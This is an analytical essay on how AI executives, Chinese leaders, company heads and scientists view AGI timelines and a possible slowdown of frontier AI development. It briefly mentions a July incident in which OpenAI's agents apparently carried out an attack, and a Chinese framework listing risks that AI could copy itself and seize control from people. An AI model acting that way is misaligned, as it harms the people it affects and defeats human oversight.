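*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He proposed combining the limit with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and rules for pacing frontier development. He argued that any federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in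 most areas.

He still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because AI could bring great benefits. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would persuade it. He wanted the United States to seek a safety agreement with China without relaxing export controls.

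Some people who share his timeline think this is much too little. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast Vance had read. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He wants companies to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and he wants governments to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

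The disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei's plan might be enough if researchers can nearly solve alignment in a year or two with the help of today's models, but if it takes a decade, nothing less than a deal with China would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but does not really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The criticism is fair because the whole case for pacing over pausing depends on that claim.

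### Did the date change, or the evidence?

Amodei's stated timeline did not get shorter between 2024 and June 2026. In October 2024, the earliest date he gave for powerful AI was 2026. In January 2026 it was about the start of 2027, and in June about the middle of 2027. Each date was one or two years away when he gave it, and the date moved later by six to eighteen months overall. These were the earliest dates he thought plausible, so his central expectation may have moved differently. But a shorter timeline cannot easily explain why he opposed a substantial slowdown in January and asked for a slower pace in September.

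New evidence of danger better explains his change in policy. He had said in January that stronger rules needed stronger evidence, and he asked for those rules in June, after Mythos. After the July incident, he called for a slower pace. In 2025 he had already put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% but asked only for transparency, so an abstract probability had not been enough to change his policy.

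Dario Amodei's view of the pace of progress also changed. He told CBS News in September that exponential growth was a warning sign, and CBS headlined a clip with his admission that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*). This is slightly puzzling, because he had forecast powerful AI for 2026 and had written in January that AI might build its own successors within one to two years. Perhaps he was struck by seeing AI start to do this in the summer.

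His argument still depends partly on when he expects powerful AI. He wants the extra time now because he thinks critical capabilities are close and today's models are finally worth studying. If he expected powerful AI in 2045, the July incident would be a reason to improve test environments, but there would be little point in slowing the whole industry. His short timeline also supports his position on chips, which hardly changed in two years and is meant to hold back a foreign rival. Once he saw enough danger, the same timeline led him to favour restraint at home as well.

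Other changes in 2026 could also have made a slowdown more attractive to him. In June he saw a "window of opportunity", with voters hostile to unregulated AI and politicians unusually willing to act. Anthropic had also moved ahead of OpenAI. His essays alone are not enough to rule out either influence.

### The other executives

Several of Amodei's competitors supported him within hours. Gibson reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed him, while Parekh also lists Demis Hassabis as a supporter and names Jensen Huang as the main dissenter. The table lists these positions with the dates each executive has given. *The Free Press Journal* reported Hassabis's date, and the news site Digg reported Shane Legg's.

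| Executive | Stated date and bar | Position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Early versions of superintelligence perhaps a couple of years away (February 2026) | Told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI was considering it |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities in two to three years (October 2026) | Publicly agreed with Amodei |
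| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 (November 2026) | Warned in September 2026 that capability must not run ahead of safety |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2026 or 2027 (January 2026) | "Dario is right" |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI has already arrived (September 2026) | Against |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Human-level AI years away, if not a decade (October 2024) | Against regulating AI research |

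The four chiefs at the top have short timelines and all favour some restraint. This seems to support the idea that people who expect AGI soon want to be careful, although the chiefs' histories complicate the pattern.

In May 2023, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to require licenses for the most powerful models. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Four months later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. By then he was more confident that AGI was near and less supportive of strict rules. He became more open to slowing down in September 2026, after OpenAI's own agents caused the incident that alarmed Amodei. Like Amodei, he shifted after a concrete failure, with no obvious change in his timeline.

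In January 2026, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade, and by October he was "updating nearer and nearer". But he had already said in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. He seems to have wanted restraint before he shortened his timeline, and to have been waiting for others to agree to it.

Musk has warned about AI for years and considers AGI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In March 2023 he signed an open letter in support of a six-month pause on training the largest models, and about four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. His predicted dates have slipped too. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest person in 2025 or 2026. His support for Amodei did not by itself require him to give anything up, and his past conduct suggests he will keep racing as long as his competitors do.

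Huang is an unusual case. He was long sceptical of dramatic forecasts, and in January 2026 he said that no researcher had a reasonable prospect of creating what he called "God AI". Eight months later he declared that AGI had arrived, and in the same month he opposed calls to slow down. His statements about "God AI" and AGI are compatible if by AGI he means a useful product that companies already sell. Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations of how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. Huang's record supports the part about capability more than the part about speed, because he believes AGI is already here and does not fear it.

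LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs, fits Mowshowitz's account better. He believes language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world, and that regulating research now would protect people from dangers that do not exist. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against his low opinion of these models, although they do not show that the models understand how objects move. His timeline estimate is two years old and would now count as short if one uses his "years", or medium if one uses his "decade".

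### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some people suspect that the chiefs' warnings about AI are advertising. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as "a positioning statement". Amodei wrote in 2024 that he had said little about AI's benefits because he did not want to sound like a propagandist. In June 2026 he rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing", and said people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real. His statements alone don't settle the matter, but outsiders can examine some of the dangers, as METR did when it investigated the July incident, which was an actual attack and so can't be explained as hype.

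LeCun made a different accusation in November 2025, saying that people seeking to capture the regulators were using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open-source models out of existence. Huang made a similar one in January 2026, saying that executives who ask governments for rules have a conflict of interest. Costly tests do favour rich companies. Amodei's proposed threshold would exempt small developers but could cover makers of large open models, including Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

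Amodei's response to the government's twenty-day ban on Anthropic's models is evidence against the cynical view. The ban hurt the company, yet three months later he was again asking for government controls. A cynic could reply that he had always wanted those controls limited to four dangers, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions, and that these limits would have made another ban less likely.

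In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but focuses on who would benefit if everyone slowed down. He points out that Anthropic was winning that competition, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares with talk of a $30 trillion market. If it persuaded everyone to slow down, it would keep its lead. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf says they have influence only because the government can punish banks.

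Karpf's point about penalties is a strong objection to voluntary monitoring, but a weaker one to Amodei's whole proposal, because Amodei also wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf correctly predicted what would happen with the share sale. Anthropic went ahead with it in November, and Amodei disclosed the training delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading.

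Arguments from motive can be made against any position. A leading company might want everyone to slow down so that it stays ahead, and a company that is behind might want the same so that it can catch up. Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies race and when it can sell to China, so Huang's opposition to a slowdown serves his interests as much as chip controls serve Anthropic's. Xiao Qian's remark about Anthropic's Chinese competitors is true, but it does not show whether Amodei would want controls if those competitors did not exist.

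An executive's sacrifices are better evidence of support for safety than statements are. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The clearest recent example is the training delay, together with the transfer of a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. A reader of StanislavKrym's post picked out the transfer from the sequel. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, because they don't know whether its next model would have been ready to train in November. Anthropic also gave up less than it would have a year earlier, because OpenAI was slowing down too. Embedded evaluators could check both points. According to Parekh, Anthropic has promised to let them publish without its editorial control, except for redactions to protect security, legal matters and confidential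 business information.

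## China's leadership

Xi Jinping, who heads the Communist Party and the state, and his senior colleagues have called AI revolutionary and its risks unprecedented, but they have not said in their main speeches on AI when they expect AGI. Chinese plans do contain target years, which foreign readers sometimes mistake for forecasts. Li Qiang, the premier, and Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who leads the party's commission on science and technology, have also made notable statements on AI.

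### What the leaders have said

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, Ding answered a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), an official summary from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, records that he expected "revolutionary transformation" from AI rather than gradual progress. He compared developing AI to driving on an expressway, where drivers don't feel safe accelerating unless they know the brakes work. Sullivan had made much the same argument about railways three months earlier.

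Ding also said that China would not "engage in excessive international competition". He warned that a disorderly contest between countries would become a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted the United Nations to play the central role in making rules. These remarks are weak evidence of what Ding believed, because a Chinese leader has most reason to deny that China is racing when speaking to foreign executives and politicians. He did not sound alarmed, since he said China already had robust regulation and was confident of managing AI well.

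Xi spoke to a domestic audience on 25 April 2025, when he chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen leaders at the top of the party. At a study session, the Politburo hears an expert lecture on one subject and Xi then gives a speech. The Politburo has held one about every six weeks under Xi, according to the translator's notes to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), but only one earlier session, in October 2018, was about AI. A professor who lectured in 2013 said preparation took more than three months, and ChinaTalk reports that there can be three dress rehearsals.

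The public learns about a session from a summary, or readout, published by the state news agency Xinhua. This particular readout matters because Xi has made few direct statements on AI and officials take their priorities from his words. A session usually announces a position Xi has already reached, and later policies sometimes quote the session. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 session.

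In the April 2025 readout, Xi told officials to master high-end chips and basic software and to spread AI through industry. He also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, noted in Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum* that China's leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented. They added that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document, but that Xi had not named any particular risk.

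Helen Toner of CSET, writing in the same collection, found it striking that the readout did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. The choice of lecturer also suggested to her that the Politburo had no special interest in the newer developments, since Zheng Nanning is an older machine learning researcher who specialises in computer vision. A short readout omits most of what people said, so someone may have raised AGI. But the drafters choose their words carefully, and they evidently did not want AGI to be the message.

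On 20 January 2026 Xi addressed ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School in Beijing, mainly about the new five-year plan (Xinhua, *Xi stresses securing good start for new five-year plan*, 2026). He also called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" (Tom's Hardware, *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*, 2026, citing the *South China Morning Post*). According to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human* (2026), he likened AI to the industrial revolution and the early internet, and warned provincial governments against reckless spending. Like Vance's comparison with the steam engine, this describes how important AI is rather than how fast it will advance. A leader who expected AGI within two or three years, and thought it would settle the contest with America,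 would probably worry less about provinces building too much.

Six months later, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech to foreign leaders, published as *Full text* (Xi, 2026). He asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", a more striking phrase than any in the 2025 readout, and said that AI must always stay under human control. He called for a global framework for AI "at an early date", and Li had asked for one "as soon as possible" at the July 2025 conference. Both men wanted rules soon, but neither linked that urgency to a forecast, so their timelines count as undated.

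### The years in Chinese plans

The most often quoted dates come from three national plans. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the first two, and the legislature approved the third in March 2026.

| Plan | Year | What officials want by then |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | 2030 | China is the world's main centre of AI innovation |
| "AI Plus" (August 2025) | 2027 | More than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents |
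| "AI Plus" | 2030 | More than 90% adoption |
| "AI Plus" | 2035 | A new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" |
| 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026) | 2030 | AI throughout industry and public services, with home-grown chips and software |

These are targets for adoption and leadership. China could meet all of them with AI well short of AGI, and could miss them even if an American company had built AGI years before. OpenAI has said that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". That is a fair reading of the 2017 plan if it refers to leadership in AI, but the plan does not show that Beijing expects AGI by 2030.

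The AI Plus targets may be indirect evidence of how quickly Chinese leaders expect AI to advance. The targets are based on AI spreading steadily for ten years, and an official who expected Amodei's "country of geniuses" by 2027 would be unlikely to plan for 2035 in this way. But planners in every country tend to extend existing trends, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also emphasized adoption more than any coming breakthrough.

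AI is far more prominent in the new five-year plan than in the last. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a second collection of comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions, against six in the 2021 plan. He also noted military language about storming "heavily fortified positions" and winning the "strategic initiative". The passage closest to AGI is much milder, encouraging researchers to explore "development pathways" towards it. The government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, did not mention AGI. The writer Johanna Costigan infers that policymakers see AGI as a longer-term goal that will take at least a few years. Her inference is reasonable, and the plans offer little basis for a more precise official timeline.

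### Does 通用人工智能 mean AGI?

The claim that the five-year plan mentions AGI depends on how one translates the plan's term, 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 can mean "general" or "general-purpose". Chinese writers use the term for AGI, but also for AI that can do many different tasks, as ChatGPT can, whether or not it matches people at any of them.

The ambiguity began to matter in April 2023, when the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能. China's top leaders had never used the term before, as the Skeptic points out in ChinaTalk's early 2025 debate between an imaginary Believer and Skeptic. ChatGPT had appeared only five months before the Politburo's call, so the leaders may have had language models in mind. A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, referred to it and contrasted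 通用 AI with specialised AI. The article was about systems that can do several tasks, and described them as being at an early stage. Party media often clarify big announcements in this way, so the article is good evidence that the leaders meant general-purpose AI in 2023.

Analysts interpret an AI term in China's five-year plan differently. In the 2026 DigiChina collection, Costigan translates it as "general-purpose" AI, while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that the plan calls for exploring artificial general intelligence.

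The 2017 plan has caused a similar disagreement. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, translates a phrase in it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and takes this as evidence that AGI was already a research goal. But "general" could describe the mathematical models rather than the intelligence. Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, although those characters appear in the phrase he quotes.

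Sometimes the context shows whether 通用人工智能 means AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with the city government's support, aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people, which is AGI on most definitions. By contrast, in a funding round that also covered the metaverse and humanoid robots, the industry ministry used the term for projects that planned data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Translators have to decide case by case, and the five-year plan mentions the term only in passing, with too little context to be sure.

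### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, thinks AGI has become a top priority for the party. He says China's strategy has two inseparable parts, breakthroughs in general models and the spread of AI through the economy. He traces the first part through many programmes. Beijing's city government promised in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI". Inner Mongolia and Anhui held AGI competitions, with large subsidies for some winners in Anhui. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai announced a programme in April 2025 that divided AGI into five fields. Johnson thinks AGI became a national goal with AI Plus.

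He is right that a government can support AGI research and put AI into factories at the same time, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. He is less convincing when he treats any support for general models as support for AGI. The AI Plus measures he calls "AGI-adjacent" include scientific models and AI agents sold as services. A government might want all of these without pursuing AGI. He also relies on Xi's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI, or "win superiority" in CSET's translation, but Xi was talking about AI as a whole, including chips and software.

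Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw current methods as promising but probably inadequate. They had found no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In *China's AI Strategy* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025), Rinehart agrees that China is competing to adopt AI rather than to reach AGI. He quotes a report that most delegates at an annual meeting of China's legislature saw AGI as distant and detached from the country's economic reality. Some delegates had called for an AGI moonshot the year before.

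ChinaTalk's Believer and Skeptic argue mostly about money and chips. The Believer cites the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, and Xi and Li's meetings with DeepSeek's founder after the company's success. The Skeptic replies that the bank's money will also pay for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. By one estimate China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but it scattered them among small data centres. The Skeptic also argues that a government racing to AGI would probably not have delayed a leading company for as long as China delayed Baidu, which showed its chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for a licence to release it to the public.

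ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, particularly on government policy. It added that a concentration of resources and a change of tone in public statements could together signal that China had begun to race. The 15th Five-Year Plan offers a little evidence of this. Triolo reports that it calls for national computing clusters and explores "ultra-large" ones. But the plan also promotes leasing computing power and lowering costs for small firms. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the national network is meant to get more out of scarce chips. Large clusters would be useful both for training AGI and for serving millions of businesses, so the plan fits either reading.

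The evidence favours Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke on the government's priorities. Officials fund some AGI research and tolerate company heads who openly pursue AGI, but they have organised national policy around self-reliance and AI adoption. There is much less evidence about what Xi privately expects. The Believer dismisses Ding's Davos remarks as diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid frightening Washington, and public documents can't rule that out. Most of these arguments also date from 2025, before AI's large advances in 2026.

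China's leaders could also respond to American beliefs about AGI without sharing them. Triolo wrote in 2025 that they increasingly sensed that the United States meant to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. If Triolo is right, they have a reason to build chips and models quickly even if they think the Americans are wrong about when AGI will arrive.

### Safety rules at home

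China requires companies to get approval before offering a chatbot to the public, which is more than any American administration has required. But the approval covers different dangers from those that worry Amodei or Hawley. Wagner and Zhou say current rules focus mainly on political content, privacy and bias. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so when Xi asks for AI that is 安全, he may be thinking of a model that escapes human control, one that leaks state secrets, or one that criticises the party.

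China has been slow to adopt broader AI rules. The State Council has been working on a general AI law since mid-2023. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, and its report listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters, according to an *Economist* article quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, so it has a reason to look for willing partners in Beijing. ChinaTalk wrote in the spring of 2025 that the Central Committee's call had not yet produced anything substantial.

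Chinese officials have written about loss of control most directly in technical guidance. In September 2024, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It lists, among other risks, that future AI could acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is not binding and gives no date for when loss of control might happen, but it shows that the danger is an acceptable subject for Chinese officials.

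The five-year plan endorses what its drafters call "trigger-based regulation". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains that regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. Amodei took a similar position in January 2026, when he wanted stronger evidence of danger before asking for stronger rules. Trigger-based regulation works well for problems that officials can see and correct, such as fake videos, but it is riskier for loss of control because the first serious case might be impossible to reverse.

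China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a launch beside the Paris summit that February, and ChinaTalk wrote about it in the spring. Documents it circulated in Paris listed, as one priority, setting early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Xi used similar language when he asked for early-warning systems two months later, which suggests that the scientists behind the association have some influence. Still, ChinaTalk described the association as mostly a place to talk to foreigners, and the international network of safety institutes does not include any Chinese institutions.

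### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's biggest diplomatic effort on AI has been to create a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and Xi later presented it at a summit of leaders, according to Fudan University. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more joined soon afterwards, and that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

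China's legislature ratified the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 6 November 2026, before any other country had done so. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China would keep working to get the organisation running (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). He said it would concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries and on helping them build their own capabilities.

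The founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) commits members to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", which could cover both flood warnings and loss of control over AI. The United States is not a member, so WAICO does little to help the two leading AI powers coordinate. Xi and Trump discussed AI outside WAICO in 2026.

The organisation is also slightly at odds with China's earlier support for the United Nations. The foreign ministry in 2023 backed talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI, and Ding called at Davos for the UN to play the central role. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese news outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape global rules outside the UN system. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended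 the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

### Why China wants to cooperate

Chinese leaders might seek cooperation because they fear AI, because they want to catch up, or because they want influence over poorer countries. These motives can coexist, but each would lead to somewhat different behaviour.

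Leaders motivated mainly by fear would probably name specific dangers, warn their own officials as well as foreigners, and accept limits on Chinese models. The record is mixed. China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people needed to be able to press a stop button. Three years later, in his Shanghai speech, Xi compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Xi did call the risks unprecedented before a domestic audience, the Politburo, although he knew that Xinhua would publish the remark. The record lacks a visible sacrifice. If regulators held back a leading Chinese model because it had failed a test for loss of control, that would be much stronger evidence of fear than any speech.

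China asks its rivals to share technology and lift restrictions, as one would expect of a country that wants to catch up. In Shanghai, Xi praised open-source AI and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's description of American chip controls. The angry official reply to Amodei's essay also fits a desire to catch up, because Amodei's plan would have slowed AI while preserving the American lead. But a country that is behind would gain most from a limit on the largest training runs, which would constrain the leader first, and WAICO's stated aims include no such limit. China's interest in cooperation also has not faded as its models have improved. Li proposed WAICO six months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, when China had less reason to feel left behind than at any time since ChatGPT appeared.

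The wish for influence best explains WAICO. In his speech welcoming it, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, AI centres with groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Countries that train their engineers on Chinese models are likely to keep using them. ChinaTalk noticed that in the April 2025 readout, Xi called AI a possible "international public good". Chinese safety researchers had used "global public good" for AI safety, which benefits everyone. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, and "international" leaves room to offer some countries better terms than others.

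China's pursuit of influence need not be cynical. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a state-run economic newspaper, argues that developing countries have far too little say in how the world governs AI, and Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai. The United States also left China an opening by withdrawing from international leadership. Toner predicted in 2025 that China would say more about helping poorer countries as this happened, and WAICO's first year has matched this prediction.

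China drafts guidance on loss of control for its own companies. A desire for influence does not explain this, and some real concern about AI is the more natural explanation. But a government can want customers for its models, relief from chip controls and a reliable way to shut AI systems down without expecting AGI soon, or at all.

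## Chinese company heads and scientists

The heads of China's AI companies talk about AGI far more openly than national leaders do, but they rarely say when they expect it and say little about limits. Chinese scientists are more divided. Some have joined Western colleagues in asking for strong controls, while others with official posts rejected American calls in 2026 for a slowdown.

### What the company heads expect

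The table gives recent statements by six company heads. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) includes several of them, and ChinaTalk quoted the older ones in early 2025.

| Company head | Statement | Timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Machines will eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work (September 2026) | Undated |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | AGI will come gradually, but progress may speed up as AI helps to build it (May 2026) | Undated; earlier "2 years, 5 years, or 10 years" |
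| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | The way to AGI is through models that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images (early 2026) | Undated |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | The company exists to explore what AGI "ultimately is" (early 2026) | Undated |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | AGI is "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" (by early 2025) | Undated |
| Robin Li, Baidu | The most powerful AI is "far from AGI", and nobody knows how to get there (by early 2025) | Undated, but sceptical |

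Wu has described the path beyond AGI in the most detail. In September 2025 he told Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou that AGI "now appears inevitable", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. He defined AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities and said it was meant to free people from 80% of routine work. He expected AI to reach the next goal, superintelligence, in three stages. It would first learn from people, then act on its own to help them, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. He placed the industry in the second stage and gave no date for the third.

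A year later, at the same conference, Wu said that the volume of machine thinking was less than 3% of human thinking and could reach 1,000 times the human total (Yicai Global, *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*, 2026; Alibaba press release). That would take growth of about 33,000 times, or 15 doublings. In 2025 Wu had said that token use was doubling every two to three months. At that pace, 15 doublings would take two and a half to four years.

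His building plans suggest a longer wait. Wu wants Alibaba to run more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that it now runs 5 to 6 gigawatts. Capacity would grow about fourfold, and if Alibaba is typical, chips and models would have to become more than 8,000 times as efficient to supply the rest of the growth in machine thinking. This is only a rough guide to what Wu expects, because he can't build faster than his suppliers allow and the volume of machine thinking measures how much people use AI rather than how capable it is.

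Liang's one forecast with a timeframe comes from an interview he gave before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China* quotes him saying AGI might take 2, 5 or 10 years. That range covers both short and medium timelines, so it is better evidence of his uncertainty than of when he expected AGI.

Liang's later views come from a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026, parts of which appear in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He has not confirmed the transcript, but it is probably genuine, at least in outline. The state-owned outlet Yicai also reported his remarks from a transcript, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, and Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round.

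In the transcript, Liang agrees that AGI will have no "critical point", but he expects progress to become non-linear because AI can speed up AI research. He also sees no ceiling to the gains from making language models larger. He thinks the main obstacle is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training ends. He thinks general intelligence will be easy once somebody solves this, but says nobody has found a method that works. His timeline therefore depends on a research breakthrough.

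The Low Down reports that Liang also invested about 20 billion yuan of his own money in DeepSeek, 40% of a 50 billion yuan funding round. This is better evidence that he takes AGI seriously than anything he told investors, although he might have invested simply because he expected DeepSeek to make money.

The other four are harder to classify. Yang mentioned ten years when describing what is worth working on, not when predicting when it will succeed. Robin Li's remarks predate the large advances of 2026 and may no longer reflect his views. Chan observes that Chinese technology leaders do not give the very short timelines that their American counterparts do. The closest thing to a warning he found was a senior DeepSeek researcher's statement in 2025 that AI could take over human work in the next 10 to 20 years.

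### Scientists who advise or lobby the state

Some of China's best-known scientists have asked for much stricter limits on AI than its company heads have. Andrew Yao (a Turing Award winner), Zhang Ya-Qin (a former president of Baidu) and Xue Lan (a policy scholar at Tsinghua University) co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. The paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, argued that people must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans in many critical areas "within this decade or the next". It called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, and for governments to be ready to license or halt the development of dangerous systems.

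This is a possibility rather than a forecast, and it extends to the end of the 2030s, but it shows that some senior Chinese scientists connect the speed of AI with a need for binding rules. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, but he did not name a year for either.

Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants China to pursue AGI but doubts that the companies know how. In 2023, as a member of China's main political advisory body, he urged the state to treat AGI as it once treated nuclear weapons and satellites. In March 2026 he told the state broadcaster CGTN that most company people who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the term to raise money, according to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. Zhu describes AGI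 as an agent that learns and grows step by step. His example is Tong Tong, a virtual child who began in a small room and now solves problems among the residents of a simulated town.

An AI system could do most office work and still not count as AGI by Zhu's definition. He gave no date for AGI, and his support for a national effort doesn't seem to depend on one. His criticism of the companies may be sincere, but it also helps his own institute, which competes with them for attention and public support.

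Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was in a "transitional phase" from weak to strong. "Strong AI" usually means something close to AGI, but a transitional phase can last any number of years. ChinaTalk also quotes him as calling AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition", which describes AI development as a race. He later became one of the most prominent Chinese opponents of a slowdown.

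### Responses to the American slowdown calls

Chinese commentators responded to Amodei's September essay within days. Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) reported in the *Global Times* that Chinese experts wanted the major AI powers to cooperate and thought that even the winner of a race could not escape AI's risks. Four days later, an investigation by the same party newspaper, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), concluded that the American executives wanted to preserve their market dominance. Both articles favour cooperation over a race, but neither treats the American proposal as a genuine offer to cooperate.

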